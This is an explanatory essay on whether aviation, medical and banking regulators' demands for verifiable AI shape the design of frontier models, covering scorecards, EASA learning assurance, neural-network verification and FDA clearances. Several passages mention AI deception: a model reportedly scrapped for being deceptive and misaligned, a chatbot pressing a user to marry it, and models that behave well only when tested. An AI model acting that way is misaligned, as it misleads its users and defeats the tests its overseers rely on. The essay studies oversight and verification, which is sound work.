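# Whether regulated niches for verifiable AI can shape the design of general-purpose frontier models

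## The question and the terms it uses

Verifiable AI is a loose term for AI systems for which an outsider can check some claim by the developer. Most buyers ask for little checking, but aviation authorities, medical device regulators and bank supervisors ask for much more. Each of their sectors is a regulated niche, where a product needs approval or must meet supervisory standards before or during use. AI policy researchers disagree about whether demand from these niches changes anything outside them. The disagreement matters most for general-purpose frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell for many uses.

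### One bank, two systems

Many banks use a scorecard to decide on credit card applications. The usual scorecard, as MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* describes it, assigns points to customer characteristics, such as residential status or time in the current job, and adds them up to get the score. The weights behind the points often come from a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each characteristic by a fixed number and sums the results.

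Explaining a refusal is then a matter of arithmetic. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) sets out the industry's standard method, known as points below maximum. For each characteristic $i$, the bank takes the highest possible value, subtracts the applicant's value, and multiplies the difference by the weight:

$$\text{shortfall}_i = \beta_i \,(x_i^{\max} - x_i)$$

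The reasons for a refusal are the items on which the applicant lost the most points. Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for each year in the current job and 3 for each year at the current address, up to ten years each. An applicant with two years in the job and eight at the address loses 32 points on the first and 6 on the second, so the refusal letter should cite short employment. A manager who thinks the job counts for too much can change the 4 to a 2, and can calculate beforehand how this would change every past applicant's score.

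If the same bank gives the same file to a frontier language model and asks for a recommendation, the model may well judge better than the card, since unlike the card it can read a letter that explains a gap in employment. But the model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, all set by training, and no single weight stands for years in a job. The model will give a reason on request, but that reason is more text from the same network, and no sum connects it to the recommendation in the way that the shortfalls connect to the score. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that the opacity of the models is a legal bar to adoption for some uses, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain decisions.

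The scorecard is an inspectable design, meaning a system built so that people can read, check and directly change its objective, rules or intermediate concepts. The language model is an end-to-end model, meaning one network trained from inputs to outputs, whose goals and intermediate steps are not in a form people can read or edit. An inspectable design can still be complex. *Comparative Analysis* also examines NeuroDecision, a credit model based on a neural network, which returns its own reason codes. The paper compares those codes with codes from a logistic regression that stands in for the network. Codes from a stand-in explain only the stand-in, and the paper concludes that they fail the rules for credit scoring.

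### Four meanings of "verifiable"

Regulators, engineers and salespeople use "verifiable" for at least four different demands. The useful test for each is whether a developer could meet it without changing the model's architecture. Here, "architecture" means the model's internal design, not the software, rules and people around it.

A readable objective is a statement of what the system is trying to achieve that someone can check against what it ought to achieve. The scorecard has one. For more capable systems there are proposals but few products. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two proposals in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers (Russell, 2024). One is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which the machine must act in a person's interests while remaining explicitly uncertain about what those interests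 are. The other, which Russell calls well-founded AI, builds systems from parts that engineers understand, combined in ways they also understand, so that people can analyse the whole as they would a nuclear power plant. Russell conceded that machines built to solve assistance games were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. An end-to-end model has a written training objective, typically to predict the next word and later to earn high ratings. But the bank buys the finished network, and the training objective does not settle which goals that network has.

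A demand for proved behaviour covers everything the model could do within some range, so it requires formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or network meets a stated property for all inputs in a stated range. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), a short article to which Russell and eight others contributed, describes formal proof as the gold standard for establishing properties of software. Such proofs are hard for neural networks, and one way round the difficulty is to use a certificate. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 paper that sets out a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the grid stays stable may be too hard, but a Lyapunov function can serve as the certificate. This is a quantity, like the energy of a marble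 in a bowl, that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the system takes. If such a function exists, the system must settle. Finding one is hard, but engineers can give that task to an AI and check the result with a small trusted program, which takes far less work.

Both parts of this demand affect architecture. Someone has to state the property mathematically, and the network has to be of a kind and size that the checker can handle. A grid controller can meet both requirements, but for a frontier language model, the property people care about is usually something like "safe", which Russell concedes is too general to define. The limits on architecture could loosen as tools improve. Better proof methods might one day cover networks that developers trained with no thought of proof, just as better interpretability research might make an existing network's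 goals readable.

Checkable outputs are a much easier demand for an end-to-end model to meet, because each answer comes with its own evidence and nobody needs to know anything about the model. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who directed the ARIA programme before Nora Ammann, gave the example of code that carries a proof, which a small trusted program then verifies. Even if the model were thoroughly deceptive, the verified code would still have the proven property. The checker is one kind of assurance layer, which is conventional software, fixed rules or a checker placed around a model to limit or verify its outputs without changing the model. Russell's "formal oracle" is the extreme case, since the AI in it may only choose which valid inference step to make next. Such a check is only as good as the specification behind it, and Ammann expects trust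 to depend more on specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proving. Many outputs, such as advice that an applicant will repay a loan, have no specification, so nobody can attach a proof to them.

The last demand is a documented development process. *Built In, Not Bolted On* (Jeong, 2026), by Seonkyu Jeong, who builds AI systems at Korea Post Financial, lists typical items: controls on where data came from, a protocol for measuring data drift, and guardrails at set checkpoints before deployment. A developer may gather such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The same file usually includes test results, which record how the finished model behaved on the cases that someone tried. Any model can be tested this way, whether or not it is readable.

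So only the demands for a readable objective and for proved behaviour constrain architecture. A developer can meet the other two by adding a checker or hiring a compliance department. This distinction is easy to lose when reading Jeong's article. Jeong observes that regulators classify AI by the domain it touches, so a decision tree and a deep network face the same rules if both screen card applications. Jeong then argues that financial firms should build compliance into the network's structure, with causal graphs and structural constraints. This recommendation goes further than the rules do, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a description of them and conclude that banks are already forcing a redesign.

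### Three predictions about the same refusal

People have offered three accounts of what would happen if a regulator rejected a frontier model for some use because nobody could show what it would do.

In the first, another company builds an inspectable system for that one use, and the frontier developer carries on as before. This produces a two-tier market, in which inspectable designs serve regulated niches and end-to-end models serve everything else. The reasoning is mostly economic. Tasks in a niche tend to be narrow enough that someone can write the objective down, and mistakes there are expensive enough that buyers will pay for evidence. Elsewhere buyers choose the more capable product. A developer that used an inspectable design for everything would incur the performance penalty, meaning the capability or revenue it gives up by not using an end-to-end model, on all of its sales to secure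 a small part of them.

Ammann has not stated this prediction outright but has moved some way towards it. The ARIA programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In 2026 Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. It still aims at niches such as grid balancing and clinical trial design, but no longer with the expectation that success there would soon set the rules for everyone. Even the original plan would not have changed the architecture of frontier models, because a gatekeeper checks outputs. ARIA also dropped a planned £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the work, because Dalrymple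 expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the needed abilities anyway. If Dalrymple was right, the upper tier may contain end-to-end models with checkers around them and few inspectable designs.

The second account is the spillover claim. Spillover is a change in products sold everywhere that is caused by a requirement in one sector or country. The claim is that a strict enough demand for evidence would change how developers build frontier models in general. Its best-known source is Russell, who reports that companies object to laws requiring high-confidence statements about the safety of these systems. They say nobody can make such statements, so the requirement would stop Western developers and leave the field to China. Russell agrees that nobody can make such statements about current systems but rejects the conclusion. In Russell's view, the companies are responsible for this difficulty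 because they chose the technology, and it gives the public no reason to drop the requirement. Russell would put the burden of proof on developers, as the law does for medicines and aircraft, and would replace the vague term "safe" with a few clear red lines, including that a system must not copy itself without permission or break into other computers. A developer that could not give the proof for an end-to-end model would have to build a different kind of system.

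The World Economic Forum article makes the same link more cautiously, saying that guarantees like those in aviation and nuclear energy "could contribute" to a shift towards AI that is safe by design. It adds that a useful red line must be hard to comply with and require much more than a simple output filter. Much of the argument depends on this condition, because if a filter or a checker satisfies the regulator, the pressure falls on the assurance layer and not on the model.

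Russell also wants the requirement to apply directly to frontier developers, with aviation as a model for the rule, and does not show that demand from airlines or banks would have the same effect on its own. William Tunstall-Pedoe makes a commercial version of the argument. *The Trust Ceiling* argues that regulators and firms will not hand work worth trillions of dollars to a black box, and that the industry's present path will fail unless it changes. Tunstall-Pedoe founded UnlikelyAI, which is developing the alternative, and so has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The proposed remedy is also milder than the diagnosis. It combines neural networks with conventional symbolic software and requires only that some part of the system not be a neural network, so a developer might be able to adopt it without rebuilding the network.

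By 2026 the comparison with aviation had spread well beyond Russell. In June Amodei proposed regulating frontier models on the pattern of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing. In September Russell criticised Amodei's separate proposal to slow development and called for certification before release, even if it takes more than a year, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story. The upfront proof that Russell asked for in 2024 would limit how developers can build a model, whereas compulsory tests of a finished model would leave them free to build it however they like.

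The third account, the relocation objection, holds that developers who dislike a demand will move, or keep the product out of the market where the demand applies, and leave the design unchanged. Legislators anticipated this. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers providers outside the Union and requires them to appoint a representative inside it. In *AI regulation*, Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold study how companies and countries behave strategically over such rules, a subject they treat as overlooked by most proposals for regulating AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, meaning the choice of a location or legal form to escape a rule, remain even though the Act applies outside the Union.

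The objection has most force against niches. A company loses little by staying out of cockpits, far less than by losing the whole European market, and it does not need to move its offices. For the developer, staying out is the same as a two-tier market, which differs only in that someone else builds an inspectable system for the cockpit. Developers can also try to change the rule. In a parable by Russell, the aircraft industry breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The aviation authority refuses to certify them because they eat the passengers or drop them in the sea, and the breeders get Congress to abolish the requirement. Russell meant the parable to describe AI companies, and had in mind the attempts to remove foundation models, the large models on which other products rest, from the EU AI Act. The parable fits poorly with his hope that a requirement will redirect an industry, since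 the breeders get the requirement abolished.

### Why frontier design is the part that matters

Russell worries that end-to-end models may acquire bad goals from their training. Developers train language models to imitate people, and the simplest way to imitate people's pursuit of goals may be to acquire similar goals. Russell's example is the chatbot that tried to persuade a user to marry it, which is an ordinary goal for a person but a bad one for a machine. Whether or not imitation is the main cause, developers do find unwanted behaviour of this general kind. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Those tests found the problem without anyone inspecting the network to identify the model's goals,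 but tests can't give the same assurance about a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

Neither an inspectable autopilot nor a readable scorecard reduces this danger. Neither system was a likely source of it, and the frontier model continues to write code and carry out tasks for its other customers with whatever goals it has. Verified systems can still limit the damage. Dalrymple's leading candidate for ARIA's tools was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now run over the open internet and face more capable attackers because of AI. Such a firewall makes a grid safer from a misaligned model, as it does from a human intruder, but it doesn't change the model's goals or let anyone read them.

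## What aviation regulators require of machine learning

Russell and Amodei both take aviation as a model for regulating AI, but they draw different rules from it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked for several years on how to approve machine learning. Its rules, still in draft, require a great deal of evidence about data, testing and limits of use, but surprisingly little about the network's internal workings.

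### Why a trained network breaks the usual chain of evidence

Makers of conventional avionics software follow a standard called DO-178C, which US and European regulators accept as a way of showing that software is airworthy. The standard requires more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm. Its levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B, where it could be hazardous, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

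Engineers start with high-level requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. They must trace every requirement to code and all the code back to a requirement. For example, a requirement to sound an alarm when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up might take a line or two of code. Engineers write tests from the requirement, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, a check known as structural coverage. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the alarm: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

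Now suppose a network trained on labelled pictures has to find the runway in a camera image. That requirement is clear enough, but nobody can refine it into requirements for individual weights, which are as hard to interpret one by one as those of the bank's language model. Structural coverage doesn't help either. The program that runs the network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and one picture exercises nearly all of it. Full coverage therefore takes almost no testing, and it gives no information about how the network will handle the next picture.

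SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, formed a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes why engineers can't rely on existing standards when working with AI. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a further mismatch: machine learning works in repeated cycles, while certification moves through fixed phases and requires documents at the end of each. It also cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and constraints on architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

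### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces the broken part of the chain with learning assurance, which it set out in a concept paper. The paper's second issue, published in March 2024, is guidance and not yet binding. Under it, developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements, copes with data it has not seen and remains robust. Their evidence comes from the data and the tests more than from the code.

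Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA inserts a second V for the data and the learning, making a W. The conventional process still applies to the rest of the system and to the aircraft-level requirements from which the network's task derives.

The applicant first describes who will use the system, for what, and under which conditions. From this comes the operational design domain, a list of the conditions that the machine-learning component must handle, with a range for each. For the runway finder, these might include altitude, time of day and weather, along with properties of the camera such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on others. The system must also watch for inputs that fall outside the domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's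 third issue, reports that EASA treats the declared domain as a proxy for traceability. <br>

According to the post, an engineer can no longer trace an output to a rule, but can show that it occurred inside the declared boundaries.

The applicant collects data from known sources, checks the labels and records every operation so that someone else can reproduce each step. The applicant then splits the data into training, tuning and test sets. In safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the others. Completeness is the hardest property to show. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. Four conditions with ten bands each give 10,000 cells, but twenty conditions would give $10^{20}$, which is too many to fill. EASA also concedes that no one can list all the possible backgrounds in a photograph. Assessing completeness therefore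 still takes a lot of expert judgement.

Before training, the applicant documents the model's architecture and explains the choice of model family, learning algorithm and loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model will do in service than in development. One classical bound is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

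where $G$ is the gap between the two error rates, $N$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The term $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns the model family can fit. Take $d = 10{,}000$, which is low for a neural network, a million training pictures and $\delta = 1\%$. The bound comes to about 0.23, so a network that errs on 1% of its training pictures might err on 24% in service. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion pictures.

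EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to use for large models, and it allows test-based bounds instead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard one, needs only 100,000 independent test pictures to limit the gap between measured and true error to about half a percentage point, with the same 1% chance of failure, whatever the size of the network. A strict demand for the first kind of bound would push developers towards small, simple models, whereas test-based bounds put no such pressure on them.

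After training, the developer measures performance on the test set, tests the model against each requirement, and checks that it still performs well under small disturbances such as sensor noise. Further tests cover fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the network fail. The developer then converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, which can involve compressing it, and must check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour. The second issue covers only models whose weights are frozen at approval, and EASA does not yet accept models that keep learning in flight.

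### What EASA demands of the model's internals

EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It defines an explainable system as one that gives people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This is a much weaker requirement than an inspectable design.

Which explanations are suitable depends on the audience. A pilot needs one that is usable in the moment, and details of a deep network's internal workings would not help on final approach. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need far more detail. EASA says their reasons include establishing causal links between a model's inputs and outputs and finding the limits within which it works. Engineers can pursue these aims by analysing a finished end-to-end model, even if they did not build it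 to be readable. EASA notes that simpler models are easier to explain and lets developers choose one if it performs well enough, but does not require them to. It also provides for cases where the "AI black box" is not opened, in which the developer must address the remaining risk by other means.

In European aviation, explainability means giving users information suited to them. The system as a whole has a readable objective, because its intended function, requirements and domain are written down. This is probably enough for a runway finder, since a network that only labels pictures has little room for goals of its own. The earlier worry about end-to-end models concerns systems that pursue goals across many tasks, and EASA's kind of explainability would not expose those goals.

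EASA is strict about where machine learning can be used. The second issue of its guidance accepts networks trained on labelled data only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which excludes software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Models that learn from unlabelled data are limited to Level D or below. EASA's reasons are limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet its harder objectives at the top levels. The amount of testing required also supports the restriction. The customary target for a catastrophic failure is no more than one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone, with 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure.

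A developer who wants machine learning in a critical function must therefore wait, or find a kind of evidence other than tests. EASA observes that high safety standards are pushing certain applicants towards "knowledge-based" AI, which reasons over an explicit store of facts and rules. This is direct evidence that a regulated niche can create demand for inspectable designs. The evidence is modest, though, because EASA notes in the same passage that learning systems still predominate in the applications it receives, and it does not suggest that any maker of general-purpose models has changed course.

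### Rules still in draft

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. At Level 0, a system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act on its own, overseen by a person who can override it; in EASA's example, the AI manages throttle and airbrakes during a descent while the pilot controls attitude and trim. At Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels and do not depend on whether people can understand how the model works, so an expert system with legible rules and an opaque neural network could both be at Level 2.

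EASA took its first step from guidance towards regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. It is the first part of a two-stage proposal, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

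On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 and two techniques that the second issue left out. These are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which includes the knowledge-based systems. The proposal therefore allows inspectable designs alongside trained networks but does not favor them.

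The third issue also covers general-purpose models, though cautiously. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA limits its scope to AI built for specific jobs and places artificial general intelligence outside what anyone can certify at present. It does consider off-the-shelf models such as large language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. A supplier might use one to transcribe radio calls and declare an operational design domain for that task alone. The supplier could hardly trace the model's training data, which frontier developers do not publish in full, but could test the model on calls recorded after its release. This approach would put the work on the supplier and leave the developer's design unchanged.

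The same post describes a concession under which systems that make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except where failure would be most catastrophic.

The industry standard that would fill in much of the detail is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. They released a draft for comment in August 2025 and were then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the document a "process standard", which fits EASA's approach, where most of the evidence concerns how developers built and tested the model.

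### What a proof looks like at small scale

Formal verification could in principle provide assurance that testing can't. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for much avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network has six layers of 50 units. It takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and heading, and scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the instruction with the lowest score.

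In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm for proving properties of such networks. One property is that the network must never advise that the aircraft is clear of conflict when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and closing fast. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input inside that range for which the network gives the forbidden advice. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

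The method relies on the simple form of the units. Each one computes a weighted sum, then outputs it if it is positive (the unit is "on") and outputs zero otherwise. Take a toy network that has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, $\max(0, x-0.5)$ and $\max(0, 0.3-x)$. To prove that the total never exceeds 0.5 for any of the infinitely many inputs, we only need to check each possible combination of units being on or off. Both can't be on, since $x$ would have to be above 0.5 and below 0.3. If only the first is on, the total is $x-0.5$, which is at most 0.5. If only the second is on, the total is at most 0.3, and if neither is on, it is zero.

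A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$, so no computer can check them one at a time. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one. Reluplex proved seven, although for one of these it ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. It found counterexamples to two others and did not finish the remaining one. Many proofs took minutes, but the longest took around fifty hours of computing.

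Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so a frontier model with hundreds of billions is more than ten million times larger. Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams whose tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. Earlier rounds included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, which is still over a thousand times smaller than a frontier model. The property to be verified was also much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. It was that slight changes to a few pixels of one given picture would not change the label.

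The kind of property to be proved is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a set of ranges. No such ranges define "a runway in fog" in a photograph or "a request that would lead to harm" in the text given to a language model. EASA's March 2024 paper calls formal methods promising for checking robustness, but adds that they appear "limited to local evaluations", meaning proofs that cover only inputs close to particular examples. EASA mainly expects test cases and does not require a proof of robustness. Such a requirement would favour small networks with few, meaningful inputs, and would put more pressure on architecture than anything else in EASA's framework.

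### Tools that someone else checks

All of this applies to AI that does safety-related work itself, on the aircraft or in services such as air traffic control. Aviation companies also use software as a tool, to write code or analyse records, and EASA has described a much easier route for such tools. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposed that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough to depend on. If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

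This principle predates AI. Under DO-178C, engineers seldom need to qualify a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, because they verify the translated code anyway. For the same reason, they can use a frontier model to write the code for the landing-gear alarm. They trace the lines to the requirement and run the three tests, and the result is as good as if a person had written it. Nobody has to know the model's goals or how it arrived at the code, so a wholly opaque model would work as well as an inspectable one, and its developer could sell it for this use without changing anything.

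Much depends on the words "fully and independently". A company that let one model write both the code and the tests would struggle to call the check independent. Other outputs are hard to check in full. EASA expects AI to help prioritise safety information, and one finalist in a competition it held in September analyses aviation safety reports. Staff can easily review the reports that such a tool ranks highest, but to find out whether it ranked an important one too low, they would have to read all the rest, which is the work the tool was meant to save. A company that skips that reading is relying on the tool and would have to qualify it under EASA's proposal.

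## What medical device regulators require of AI

EASA gathers most of its evidence from how a developer built and trained a network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, pays more attention to whether the finished product works for its maker's stated purpose. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, apparently without ever requiring a readable model.

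### Permission for a stated use

A company that applies to FDA has to state the product's intended use, meaning what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. A company could need FDA's permission to sell an image network that flags possible strokes in hospital scans, while another company could sell the same network for sorting holiday photographs without permission.

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k), a route for products of moderate risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, the predicate, in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. If there is no suitable predicate, the company can take the De Novo route. FDA then creates a new type of device and writes special controls, rules that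 every later product of that type must meet.

FDA writes special controls for each new type of device, so they would be an obvious place to require readable models if the agency wanted them. In May 2025 it authorised software from Clairity that estimates breast cancer risk from a mammogram. The controls, which Innolitics' *DEN240047* (2025) reproduces, require a technical description of the algorithm, including its inputs and outputs, and data showing that the software checks whether an image is good enough to use. They also require warnings on the label, including one that users should consider other clinical information. A company can write the technical description for a deep network as easily as for a scorecard. A reviewer can learn from it the kind of network and its inputs and outputs, but not why the network rated one woman's risk as high.

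The public record is incomplete because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears but not of the applications that fail. Reviewers may have privately pressed some companies to simplify their models. Still, the FDA has cleared many devices that use models nobody can interpret.

One of them is a triage tool from Aidoc, a maker of radiology software. The tool examines CT scans of the body and flags those with suspicious findings so that a radiologist can look at them sooner. FDA cleared it on 7 January 2026, and the public summary describes it as a "foundation model-based" AI system. A foundation model learns from a very large, loosely labelled dataset before its developer adapts it to particular tasks. Older tools typically had one algorithm for each condition, whereas Aidoc's multi-condition tools now cover up to 11. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by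 a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, found the phrase "foundation model" in only two public summaries by May 2026, both for Aidoc products.

Other companies probably use foundation models without calling them that in their FDA filings. In December 2024 FDA cleared a rib fracture tool that Aidoc later announced as the first to come from its foundation model, but the summary on FDA's site mentions only deep learning. Innolitics lists 14 devices in all. Its evidence for eight of them is indirect, from press releases and research papers, and it concedes that one of the eight runs on an older design. It thinks companies choose familiar words to make their products look more like the predicate and to tell competitors as little as possible. If so, the 510(k) route has influenced how companies describe their architecture more than the architecture itself. Qure.ai, by contrast, told FDA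 that it had switched its chest X-ray tool from one kind of neural network to another, a vision transformer, and FDA cleared the new version in January 2026.

Aidoc's clearance shows that a developer in this niche can move to a larger, less specialised end-to-end model and still get clearance. But the model still specialises in medical images, so this doesn't show whether a general-purpose frontier model could be cleared.

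### From speech to an insulin dose

UpDoc, a Californian company, sells an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between doctor's visits. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 as K253281. The predicate was d-Nav, an older dose calculator into which patients type their readings. According to HLTH (2026), the company announced UpDoc in June 2026 as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind with patient-facing large language models.

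FDA's documents describe voice and chat interfaces and a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)", but they don't mention a language model. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. That is hard to reconcile with the company's announcement. FDA may be counting only the dose calculation as the device function it reviewed, but this is a guess. The discussion below assumes, as the company says, that a language model conducts the conversations.

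In UpDoc's web portal, the clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and a rule for adjusting the dose. The summary that FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter leaves all of these to the clinician. In a hypothetical example, a clinician prescribes 20 units of long-acting insulin each evening, with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL before breakfast. Every three days, the rule averages the last three morning readings and adds 2 units if the average is between 131 and 180, or 4 units if it is higher. If any single reading is below 70, the rule cuts the dose by 4 units at once.

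The patient's first two readings are 158 and 166. On the third morning the patient tells the app, "I was one sixty-two, and I took my twenty units last night." The software has to convert this into data: a fasting glucose of 162, a dose of 20 units taken, and no symptoms. FDA's documents confirm that patients can report this information by voice but don't explain how the conversion works. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers the method from UpDoc's patents. One patent describes a language model that receives an agenda for the conversation and a set of blanks to fill, such as the glucose value. Innolitics thinks the software then checks the values, perhaps by asking the patient to confirm them, and passes them to a separate program.

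The calculation itself is more certain. A component called the Clinical Service works out the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. The three readings average 162, so the rule adds 2 units and the new dose is 22. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, the system limits any change to 20%, so it would accept any dose from 16 to 24 units. The app then gives the patient the new dose, and according to the patents the language model speaks it. If the patient had reported a symptom that the clinician's plan did not cover, the system would have locked and told the patient to seek medical attention.

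The dose rule is an inspectable design, since the clinician can read it, change it and work out the result by hand. The language model around it can be as opaque as any other because it never chooses a dose, but it can still get a fact wrong. If the patient says "fifty-two", a dangerously low reading, and the software records 152, the average comes to about 159 and the rule raises the dose to 22 units. With the right number, the rule would have cut the dose to 16, and the app could have told the patient to eat something sweet. The 20% limit keeps the error small, but it doesn't stop the dose from moving in the wrong direction. FDA accepted software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether people could use the app safely, with no clinical testing. The public documents give no error rate for spoken readings.

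FDA also cleared a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without applying again, such as adding new insulin products or languages. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every such change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic". This does not require an inspectable design, because deterministic software only has to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, and a neural network with frozen weights can do that. The condition also covers only changes under the plan, so a company that wanted a network to choose the dose could submit a new application, probably with much more evidence.

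Even so, the case supports the view that niches keep inspectable designs in use. Innolitics advises companies to put the language model outside a core of fixed clinical rules unless they are willing to go through De Novo, so the cheaper route to market favours a readable core. That pressure applies only to the core. In 2024 the trade press reported that UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google. It is not publicly known which models the cleared version uses, but nothing in the clearance would have required OpenAI or Google to alter a model.

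### Advice that a doctor can check

Some medical software never needs FDA's permission, because Congress has excluded certain tools that advise clinicians from the definition of a device. FDA published a revised guide to this exclusion on 6 January 2026. The law firm Covington sets out the four conditions:

- The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It must work with medical information, about a patient or in general.
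- Its recommendations must go to a health professional, not to the patient.
- The professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

Aidoc's tool fails the first condition, and UpDoc's app fails the third. A program that reads a patient's record and suggests a change of treatment to the doctor might meet all four.

A program might advise a doctor to stop a patient's metformin, a common diabetes drug, and explain that the patient's kidney function has fallen to 25 on the usual scale and that the drug's label rules out its use below 30. The doctor can check the test result and the label in a minute or two. An account of which parts of the network were active would not help the doctor check this advice, and the FDA warns against overloading clinicians with information. It wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood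 and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research.

Software can therefore qualify for the exclusion by giving a justification, and it matters little whether that justification is also the cause of the output. A language model might reach its advice some other way and then find the label to support it. The doctor's check would work just as well, because it compares the advice with the source. Credit scoring is stricter, since a reason taken from a stand-in model fails the rules even if it sounds sensible. Medical software of this kind needs only checkable outputs, which an end-to-end model can supply.

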